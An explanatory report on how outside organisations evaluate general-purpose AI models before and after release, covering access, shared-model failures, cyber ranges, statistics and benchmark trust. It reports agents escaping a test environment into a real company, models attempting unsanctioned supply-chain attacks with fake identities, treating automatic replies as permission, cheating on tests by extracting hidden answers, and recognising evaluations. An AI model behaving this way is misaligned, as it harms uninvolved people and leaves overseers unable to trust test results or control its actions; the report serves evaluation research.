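# External evaluation of general-purpose AI models before and after release

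## What is external evaluation, and why does a model behind many products need it?

A general-purpose AI model, or foundation model, is one that a company (the developer) trains on broad data so that it can do many different tasks. Other companies build applications, or downstream products, on top of it. For instance, Klarna's AI assistant runs on OpenAI's models. External evaluation is the testing or analysis of such a model, or of the developer's practices around it, by people outside the developer.

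Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026 that most safety testing still happens inside the companies that develop the models. The head of one policy nonprofit told NPR, for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, that there are a few dozen outside evaluation organisations worldwide.

### From training to product

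To build a language model, a developer starts with a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and tunes them on a very large body of text until the network predicts text well. Further training on examples, ratings and tasks turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. An outsider who gets several checkpoints can work out when in training a behaviour appeared.

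The next stage is internal deployment, when the developer's own staff use the model, often months before the public sees it. A model can do damage before it has any customers. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) left their test environment during a cybersecurity exercise and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The developer releases the model to the public through its own app, through an API (an interface that lets other companies' software send requests and receive answers), or by publishing the weights. To build a product, a firm then writes standing instructions for the model, connects it to a database or search tool, perhaps trains it a little further on its own examples, and offers the result to its customers.

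An outsider can in principle examine the model at each of these points. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for stricter outside checks on the leading developers, reports that in practice most evaluators get the same public access as ordinary users, and only a few see a model early. Some evaluators object that examining the finished model misses behaviour that arises during training or in the developer's own use, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

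That objection had some effect in November 2026, when OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations for work at earlier stages. Depending on the task, they may receive checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will analyse models while they train. METR will concentrate on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research will check, among other things, the claim that models have not tried to subvert their developers' controls during internal use. Transluce will look at OpenAI's own tests after training and, in 2027, at how the company uses their results to decide that a model is ready for release. These are plans for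 pilot projects, so there are no findings yet.

METR has already finished one study of this type at Anthropic. The company gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

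Anyone who reads a test result needs to know whether the evaluator tested the model or the system. The model is the weights, and the system is the model plus its standing instructions, the tools it can use, the filters that block certain requests or answers, and the monitors that watch for misuse. Suppose an evaluator asks for instructions to make a poison and gets a refusal. The model may have refused, or a filter may have stopped the request before the model processed it. If it was the filter, a product that uses the same model without that filter could give the instructions. A test result may also no longer apply once the system changes, even if the weights stay fixed, for example when a developer gives the model a new tool.

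### Evaluation, audit, failure analysis and interpretability

Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. Most commonly, the evaluator gives the model a set of questions or scenarios and studies the responses. SecureBio, a nonprofit, does this to find out how capable models are in biology.

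An audit is narrower. The auditor starts from a claim the developer has made or a standard the developer should meet, gathers evidence systematically, and gives a conclusion others can rely on. METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models is an early example. Brundage and colleagues place that review at the lowest of their four proposed levels of assurance, and they say that auditing in their full sense does not exist yet.

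Failure analysis tries to establish how and why something went wrong. The outside investigation that followed the break-in at Hugging Face is an example.

Interpretability methods explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Goodfire's researchers will use these methods to look for unwanted behaviour as it forms in OpenAI's training runs.

### What a shared base does to a flaw

When many products run on the same model weights, they all share any defect in those weights. A firm that uses the model through an API can do little about the defect because it sees neither the weights nor the training data. It can reword its instructions, add a filter, change supplier or, where the developer offers the service, train the model further on its own examples. These measures work around the defect, which remains in the base model until the developer changes that model. Firms that build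 on published weights are better off because they can inspect and retrain them, though they cannot learn from the weights alone what data the model was trained on.

Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised the idea in 2021. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result as showing that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker individually but leave society worse off than several noisier, independent judges would, because the decision-makers' failures coincide.

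*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) turned this into a measurement. A person suffers "systemic failure" if every system they meet fails them. The measure divides the observed rate of systemic failure by the rate that would result if each system's failures fell on people independently:

homogenisation = P(all systems fail the same person) ÷ [P(system 1 fails) × P(system 2 fails) × …]

If three systems each fail 10% of people and their failures are independent, one person in a thousand is failed by all three. If the systems share a base model and fail exactly the same people, that rises to one in ten, or 100 times as many. Each system is 90% accurate in both cases, so testing the products one at a time will not reveal the difference.

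The best field evidence comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a vendor that has applicants play short online games and then uses algorithms to decide whether to recommend them. The records cover 3.4 million applicants, 4.2 million applications and 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none; among those who applied to ten, 4% were recommended for none. Both rates are higher than independent decisions would produce. The researchers compared these results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, which did not share a single screening vendor. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected everywhere was close to what independent decisions would produce.

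They also reran the vendor's models on a random sample of applicants to see what would have happened if these people had applied elsewhere. Each would have been recommended by at least 52 of the 495 models. But an applicant who tried a realistic range of jobs would have needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

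This is strong evidence that employers who share a supplier can end up rejecting the same applicants, but it is weaker evidence about foundation models. The 555 pymetrics models, which cover 1,746 positions, are classifiers that sort applicants into two groups using the same stored game results. The study covers only one vendor, and the researchers had no independent measure of how good the applicants were, so they cannot say which rejections were mistakes.

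### Do models from different developers fail alike?

If different models did not make the same mistakes, a firm could protect itself by choosing a different supplier from its competitors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether they do, using more than 350 language models. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

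On Helm, when two models both missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On Hugging Face the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more than others, but on Helm this added only about two percentage points. Accuracy had a larger effect, as two models that were each one standard deviation better than average agreed about 13 points more often. One pair, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed, so a customer who bought both for variety would have got almost none. The researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two models.

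Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market with real résumés, in which every firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. With 20 firms choosing at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. With 20 firms each using a language model picked at random from the researchers' set, about 20% got none. If all 20 firms used the same model for the same job description, they would all interview the same quarter, and the other 75% would get no interviews. Some of those people may have been poor candidates. But in a version where each firm hires one person and each person takes one job, applicants who found work got jobs closer to their first choice when all firms used a single model, because those with offers had more to choose from.

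Whether such agreement is excessive depends on what one expected. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, point out that the simplest benchmark ignores how hard the questions are. Two independent models with accuracies p₁ and p₂ should both be right or both be wrong with probability

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

which for two models at 80% comes to 68%. Now let half the questions be so easy that both models always get them right, and let each model get 60% of the harder half. Each is still 80% accurate, but they now agree 76% of the time, although neither has anything to do with the other beyond facing the same questions.

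When Jo and colleagues accounted for question difficulty in the benchmark and reanalyzed data from the same two leaderboards, the excess agreement shrank a great deal and became slightly negative for some pairs. But their second experiment suggests that this adjustment can hide real correlation. When they estimated difficulty from OpenAI's models alone, the correlation among those models nearly disappeared, though the models presumably share much of their design and data. The correlation returned as the researchers added models from other companies. A question that one family of models gets wrong for a shared reason looks hard if the data include no other models that get it right. The researchers say they cannot yet tell which explanation holds for Helm.

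Whether separate models fail together more than they should is an open question. The case for examining a shared base does not depend on the answer, because products that run on the same weights have the same defects. The answer does affect how far a firm can escape those defects by changing supplier, and at present it would be unwise to assume that it can.

### Why outsiders, and what a test of the base leaves open

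One thorough evaluation of the underlying model can serve every firm that builds on it, and few of those firms could evaluate it themselves. Brundage and colleagues argue against leaving the evaluation to the developer because teams that work closely together stop voicing doubts, and a company that wants to ship a product has an interest in finding it safe. They also cite tests by the British and American government institutes, which found safety problems that developers fixed before release. Several of the paper's writers work for evaluation organisations and so have a stake in the conclusion, but the fixed problems are stronger evidence than the arguments about teams and incentives.

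Testing a base model cannot settle how each product built on it behaves in its own setting. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, give the example of speech recognition. These systems make more errors with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and a tester can measure that in the model. The consequences of the errors depend on where the system is used. In a courtroom, the faulty transcript may become part of the official record and count against a defendant. The developer cannot test whether a clerk will correct it first, because that depends on the court. Raman and colleagues therefore want the firms that deploy a model to run their own evaluations.

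In the hiring study, an evaluator who had only the pooled figures would have passed the vendor despite adverse impacts on Black applicants in some positions. US guidelines treat a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below four-fifths of the most selected group's rate. Across all pymetrics positions, the algorithms recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, which is well above that threshold. But when Bommasani and colleagues looked at each position separately, about one in ten showed an adverse impact on Black applicants.

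### Who the evaluators are

Outside evaluators differ in who pays them, what they may see and what they look for. An evaluator can also have other business ties to the developer. NPR noted that Accenture, a consulting firm that now has evaluators embedded at Anthropic, also has a separate business relationship with the company.

| Kind of evaluator | Example | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Government institute | UK AI Security Institute | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, some of them before release |
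| Nonprofit | METR | Dangerous or unexpected behaviour that a developer's own tests may have missed |
| Commercial firm | Irregular | Cybersecurity abilities, for example those of OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| Academics | Kim and colleagues, mostly at Cornell University | Whether models from different developers make the same mistakes |
| Independent users | "Pliny the Liberator", a pseudonymous tester | Whether clever prompts get released models past their safeguards |

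## How do outsiders test what a model does before release?

Outside evaluators use four kinds of test before a release. A capability test measures what a model can do when the tester tries to get its best performance. A tendency test measures what the model does when its instructions leave it room to misbehave. A safeguard test measures how hard it is to get past the developer's protections. A trial with human participants measures how much better people do at a task with the model's help than without it.

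All four follow roughly the same steps, which are easiest to see in a capability test. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, attack a simulated company network. It reported the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

### From a possible harm to a task

The evaluator first decides which harm to examine and works out how a model could contribute to it. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, gives the example of a model's coding ability leading to an attack on critical infrastructure. The path to harm also determines what kind of user the test should imitate. If the concern is misuse by an inexperienced criminal, the prompts should read as if an inexperienced person wrote them, and AISI suggests taking them from recorded conversations with such users.

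Evaluators can also check a developer's claims. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, recommends rerunning the developer's own tests when a result is surprising or close to a danger threshold. Outsiders sometimes lack the means to do this. Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained the models for harmful uses to see how dangerous an attacker could make them. Few outside organisations could repeat that work, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead, and changed the training process after their comments, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

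Next, the evaluator needs tasks. Many harms are too dangerous to test directly, so evaluators use substitutes and have to check that success on the substitute is related to the harm. In cybersecurity, the usual substitute is a "capture the flag" challenge, where the model must break into a computer system and retrieve hidden text. AISI has 95 narrow cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

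These tasks test one skill at a time, but a real attacker has to chain many steps together. AISI therefore began to build "cyber ranges", simulated networks with several kinds of machine (Ghanem, 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*). AISI tested Mythos Preview on a range called "The Last Ones", which requires a 32-step attack that starts with exploring the network and ends with full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

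Irregular, a commercial evaluator, also uses real targets. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes one of the test suites it used on the OpenAI model, in which the model attacks current off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. Using real targets removes the concern that a simulated one was too easy, but nobody can know in advance whether such a task has a solution.

### Getting the model's best performance

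A model that fails a task may lack the ability, or the tester may have failed to draw it out. Elicitation is the effort to rule out the second explanation. The tester tries different prompts and settings, gives the model software tools, trains it further on similar tasks, or asks the developer for a version without safeguards. AISI keeps the tasks used for this tuning separate from those in the final test, since a model tuned on the test itself would score too high. In 2024, it said it was a long way from being able to claim that it got as much out of a model as a determined user could.

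One simple form of elicitation is to let the model work for longer. Testers measure this in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes. On the 32-step network, AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at the limit, so the result is a minimum estimate of its ability. AISI has since reported that raising the limit changes which tasks models can solve and how fast the field seems to be advancing.

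### Repeated runs and a score

A model can take a different route each time it gets the same task, so one attempt is little evidence of what it can do. AISI ran Mythos Preview on the network ten times, and the model took over the whole network in three of those runs.

Counting only successes wastes information, especially when a task is so hard that most models never finish it. AISI also counted the steps each model completed. Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 and never finished the task. Partial scores like these can show that a model is getting close to finishing a task before it succeeds.

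Interpreting a failed test also requires knowing where the model got stuck. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. But it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure provides little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

Computers can score break-in tests automatically because the model either obtains the flag (a hidden string of text) or does not. Written answers are harder to score, so AISI has experts write a marking scheme, has a second language model apply it, and checks that model's marks against those of human experts.

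### What three successes in ten can establish

Suppose Mythos Preview has some true success rate on the 32-step network, the share of attempts that would succeed if AISI could run it for ever. Three successes in ten suggest 30%, but a model with a rate of 20% or 50% could easily produce the same result. A confidence interval gives the range of rates that fit the data reasonably well. For small numbers of runs, a good choice is the interval that the American statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

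[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share of successes, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If evaluators used this method many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that the success rate stays the same.

With p = 0.3 and n = 10, the numerator is 0.492 ± 0.343 and the denominator is 1.384, so the interval is very wide, from about 11% to 60%. The model would take over the network in about one of every nine attempts at the low end and in more than half at the high end.

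AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which AISI received later, solved the same network in six of ten attempts. The interval for that success rate is about 31% to 83%, and much of that range also fits the older result, so the apparent doubling could be due to chance.

Two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is real. A more direct check is to shuffle all 20 attempts, nine of which succeeded, at random into two groups of ten. The groups differ by three or more successes in 37% of shuffles, so the two results alone do not establish that the newer checkpoint is better. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 42 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

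The newer checkpoint also solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. This makes a real improvement more likely than the result on the 32-step network alone would suggest.

The same caution applies to comparisons between models. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the 32-step network, Digital Watch reported two successes in ten, and AISI later reported three in ten. A gap that small is not enough to rank models. More runs would help, but each one can use up to 100 million tokens. AISI has released a tool for determining when to stop running a task, so evaluators can focus on tasks where the uncertainty is still large.

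### Comparing the score with something

A success rate means little unless the evaluator compares it with human performance, an earlier model's performance, or a threshold. AISI assigns each of its narrow cyber tasks a human completion time, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, limited to 2.5 million tokens per task, that length was 16 minutes.

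The human completion times in this comparison are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the low token limit, so its results on them show only a minimum level of ability.

A threshold requires someone to say beforehand what result would count as dangerous. AISI wants to define each threshold by a set of tests with passing scores fixed in advance. It also writes down its methods, the format of its results and a draft report before it gets the model. This makes it harder to choose a convenient interpretation later and saves time when a release is close.

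AISI's next range shows how quickly a test can become too easy. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building "Zero Energy", a better-defended network with no planted route for an attacker, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. In December 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in all 12 attempts. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 attempts that ran to completion, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The exact success rate is still uncertain after 12 successes in 12 attempts, since the Wilson interval runs from 76% to 100%, but luck can't plausibly explain the gap between these models and one that always fails.

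The implications for real companies are less clear. An error in the set-up let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to keep out of reach at the start. The network also had no security staff to respond to an attack, and AISI had turned off some of the usual Windows protections because they did not work well in the simulation, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). These conditions made the test easier than an attack on a well-run company. However, AISI thinks that better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the models' performance. The test is good evidence that these models can find their own way through an unfamiliar, fairly well-protected network, but it provides little evidence about whether they would get past an active security team.

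### What a model tends to do

A model that can attack a network may never do so unless someone asks. To find out whether it would attack without being asked, the tester has to give it an ordinary task and watch what it does, without pushing for a particular result.

AISI could draw ideas for such a test from an incident in one of its own cyber evaluations. In July 2026, models in that evaluation acted against real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the exercise. In the worst case, according to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker inserts malicious code into software that other people install.

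AISI used this incident and similar ones to design a test of GPT-6 Astra, which it ran before the model's public release. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) describes the test. The model gets a difficult cybersecurity challenge in a simulated environment, which includes a simulated internet with open-source projects. Attacking those projects might help the model with the challenge, but the projects are outside the challenge's scope. AISI counts the runs in which the model carries out a complete attack on them.

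GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, while GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Even with only 50 runs of each, chance would be unlikely to explain the gap between Astra and Sol. The zero for GPT-5.5 is less informative because, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, AISI ran a smaller set of tests on that model.

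The records of the runs are more informative than the percentages. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute correct security reviews. Unlike the older models, which never asked for permission, Astra often asked before an attack and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

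To test whether Astra had merely misunderstood vague instructions, AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Help Net Security reports that Astra still occasionally completed an attack on the simulated internet. Vague instructions therefore cannot explain all of the behaviour, although "occasionally" suggests that clear ones made it less common.

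Astra may have acted as it did because it recognised the simulation, which AISI considers the main limitation of its results. The 29.2% rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often the model would attack real projects. AISI had also switched off the filters that normally block such activity. The comparison between models is more reliable than the rate itself, but a model that is better at recognising simulations could behave differently for that reason alone. OpenAI's own safety overview describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope.

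AISI has since built a larger test of this kind, with 100 scenarios. The wider range makes it less likely that a result depends on a quirk of one set-up. But all the scenarios test for a failure that evaluators already know about. AISI had concluded in its September findings, according to Help Net Security, that spotting new kinds of failure is still an unsolved problem.

### Whether the safeguards hold

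To test a model's refusals and the filters around it, the evaluator leaves them on and tries to get past them. The basic measurement is how much skill and time this takes.

AISI has tested the safeguards of many models and eventually found a way past all of them, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, which covered the institute's first trends report in December 2025. But over several generations of models, the time its testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a single technique that works on a wide range of forbidden requests, rose from minutes to several hours. This delay is a real improvement if most attackers give up early, though it does little to stop an attacker who has weeks to spare.

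The protections around a product need testing as well. In July 2025 a team from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI had early access to learn how the system worked, but it did the main testing after release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the team found two weaknesses that could have let an attacker take control of the session, and that its demonstration attack worked about half the time. The team first thought the weaknesses were useless to an attacker and changed its mind only after further work, so a shorter test would have made the product look safer than it was.

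The result depends heavily on who does the testing. The Frontier Model Forum warns that even expert teams may miss new techniques for bypassing safeguards, and that the most dangerous ones may be discovered only after release. A team that fails to bypass the safeguards has shown only that they held against that team for the duration of the test.

### Trials with people

Whether a model makes a person more dangerous depends partly on the person, who may ask the wrong questions, miss a mistake in an answer, or lack the manual skill to follow good advice. Developers sometimes ask experts to judge how much a model would help. For GPT-5, OpenAI had specialists try their own biological scenarios on a version of the model that refuses nothing and score how useful its guidance would be to a novice. This method is quick, but the scores are experts' guesses about how a novice would do.

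A randomised trial can measure how much language models help people carry out a task. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with language models or with the internet alone. The participants then attempted a series of real laboratory tasks that together stand in for a more complex virology procedure.

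Of the participants with access to the models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference well within what chance would produce. The group with the models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but even that gap fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with the models having helped moderately, made no difference, or even hindered participants somewhat.

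This result contrasts with models' scores on written tests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperformed PhD-level experts at answering questions about laboratory problems. An evaluator who relied on those answers could easily have expected novices with a model to do much better at laboratory work. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not help novices that much. It does not rule out a modest effect, because so few people in either group finished. It also did not test the much stronger models that developers have released since.

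Such trials are slow, and this one ran from June to August 2025, longer than most evaluators have access to an unreleased model. AISI therefore sees these trials mainly as a way to learn what level of ability should cause concern, which evaluators can then track with quicker automated tests.

### How results reach the release decision

Developers usually decide in two stages, according to the Frontier Model Forum. They first check whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. If it has, they add safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outside results can inform either stage, but the developer makes the decision.

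A high score on a dangerous capability does not necessarily stop a release. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI responded by strengthening its protections against misuse and unauthorised actions, then released the model. OpenAI also retests techniques that got past its safeguards in earlier rounds of testing to check that they no longer work.

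Test results sometimes stop a release. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but withheld it because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope or describe its work accurately to users. Eastern Eye attributes that decision to OpenAI's internal tests. AISI had found a similar problem with scope in the preceding model, but there is no public evidence that its report affected the decision.

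Outside testers have to report problems early enough for the developer to fix them and for someone to test the fixes. AISI estimates that a light, automated evaluation takes one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. A standard evaluation, which includes some work by human experts, takes one to two weeks of testing, and a thorough one can take several weeks.

AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, but evaluators often get less. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outsiders commonly have 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment of GPT-6 Astra to fit the five business days it had agreed on, then received four.

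SecureBio's four business days spanned six calendar days, or 144 hours. According to Help Net Security, GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours. An evaluator can run many copies at once, but six days would allow only three such runs in a row. If the first batch revealed a mistake in the set-up, like the one AISI found in Zero Energy, there would be little time to correct it and start again. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier, similar version of the model, which would give evaluators more time. They would then have to show that the two versions are similar enough for the results to apply to the later one, and AISI says nobody yet knows how to define "similar enough".

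## How far can the result of a test be trusted?

A test before release is useful only if the model's behaviour in the test is a good guide to its behaviour in use. It can be a poor guide if the tester doesn't get the model's best performance, the tasks measure the wrong thing, or the questions have leaked or contain mistakes. The model may also exploit the scoring, recognise that it is being tested, or hold back on purpose.

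### Weak elicitation

Weak elicitation makes a model look less able than it is. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked models to tell records of tests from records of real use. Earlier researchers had picked five questions that worked well with one OpenAI model and put the same five to every model. When Li and colleagues chose the questions separately for each model, scores rose by up to 0.08 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best and worst of their 12 models were only 0.13 apart.

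Evaluators adapt their methods to each model and treat a low score as a minimum estimate of the model's ability. UK AISI also suggests testing again when other developers release better agent software, because the new software may bring out abilities that the first test missed.

### Tasks that measure something else

A test has construct validity if it measures the quality it claims to measure. Written questions about laboratory problems, for example, poorly predicted how much models helped the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial.

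*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles from leading machine-learning conferences, warns that benchmarks can misdirect research and policy when their tasks poorly represent the qualities they are meant to measure. It offers benchmark designers a checklist. The most convincing check is to compare scores with results outside the test, but this is hard before release, when few people have used the model for real work. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results apply beyond the settings an evaluator has tried.

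### Leaked and faulty questions

If a model saw the test questions and their answers during training, it can score well from memory. For a model that remembers a share c of the answers and would get a share a of the rest right, the expected score is

c + (1 − c) × a

A model that would score 60% without having seen the test scores 68% if it has memorized a fifth of the answers. Readers could easily mistake the 8-point difference for the progress of a new version.

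Mistakes in the answer key have the opposite effect. If the key is wrong on 5% of questions, a model that answers everything correctly scores 95%. A higher score would suggest that the model had learned the key, including its mistakes. These mistakes matter most near the top of the scale, where the key's error rate can be larger than the differences between models' scores.

Answers can also leak during the test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that its questions came from BrowseComp, a benchmark for web research, and decrypted the answer key, according to Russell Coleman's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*, a March 2026 post on Anthropic's engineering blog.

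Evaluators can protect a test by keeping its questions private and replacing them regularly. They can also have experts check the questions that every strong model gets wrong, since the error may be in the answer key.

### Models that exploit the scoring

Training rewards a model for high scores, so it may learn ways to raise the score without doing the task. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes models that search for files with names like "grader.py" and reason about what the grader will reward. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models exploited flaws slightly more often when they were allowed to reason more, although the effect varied a lot between models.

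METR ran into this problem when it tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. A time horizon describes how long a software task can be before a model's success rate drops to half. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person and fits a curve to the model's results:

P(success on a task that takes a person t hours) = 1 ÷ [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. The hours are human working time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the figure therefore does not measure how long a model can run.

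METR (2026) caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol put code into its interim submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

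| Treatment of the cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each treatment has a flaw. Counting the runs as failures may underrate Sol, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits Sol with work it did not do. Leaving them out removed all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and may also bias the result upwards if Sol mainly cheated when it was stuck. If Sol cheated without METR noticing, those runs count as successes under all three treatments. METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

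The shape of the curve helps explain why the estimates are so far apart. With β set to 1 for illustration, horizons of 11.3, 71 and 270 hours correspond to success rates of 59%, 90% and 97% on eight-hour tasks. A few more successful runs are enough to raise the rate from 90% to 97%, but that increase almost quadruples the horizon.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that someone who saw only "11.3 hours" would place Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Someone who saw only "270 hours" would place it far ahead of both. The first reader could not have learned this from the interval of 5 to 40 hours, which covers the uncertainty under one scoring rule but not the effect of choosing a different rule. A single number is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports how often the model cheated and how much the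 estimate changes under other rules. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR could give a much tighter range, from 75 to 350 minutes.

Test results also depend on the choice of tasks and test software. When METR (2026) updated both in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. That conclusion may well be right, but the time-horizon test did little to support it.

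To limit cheating by models, evaluators read transcripts, close the loopholes they find and rerun the tasks. They also have to word prompts and task instructions carefully, since METR believes these affect how often a model cheats.

### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. Li and colleagues measured this ability directly on 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Their score is the probability that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model scored highest within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

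These scores probably overstate what models notice unprompted, because the researchers asked the models outright. This assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. The real conversations came from public collections, which may not resemble a developer's actual traffic.

Another method is to count how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that this rate rose from 20% to 80% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 during training. In June 2026, Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

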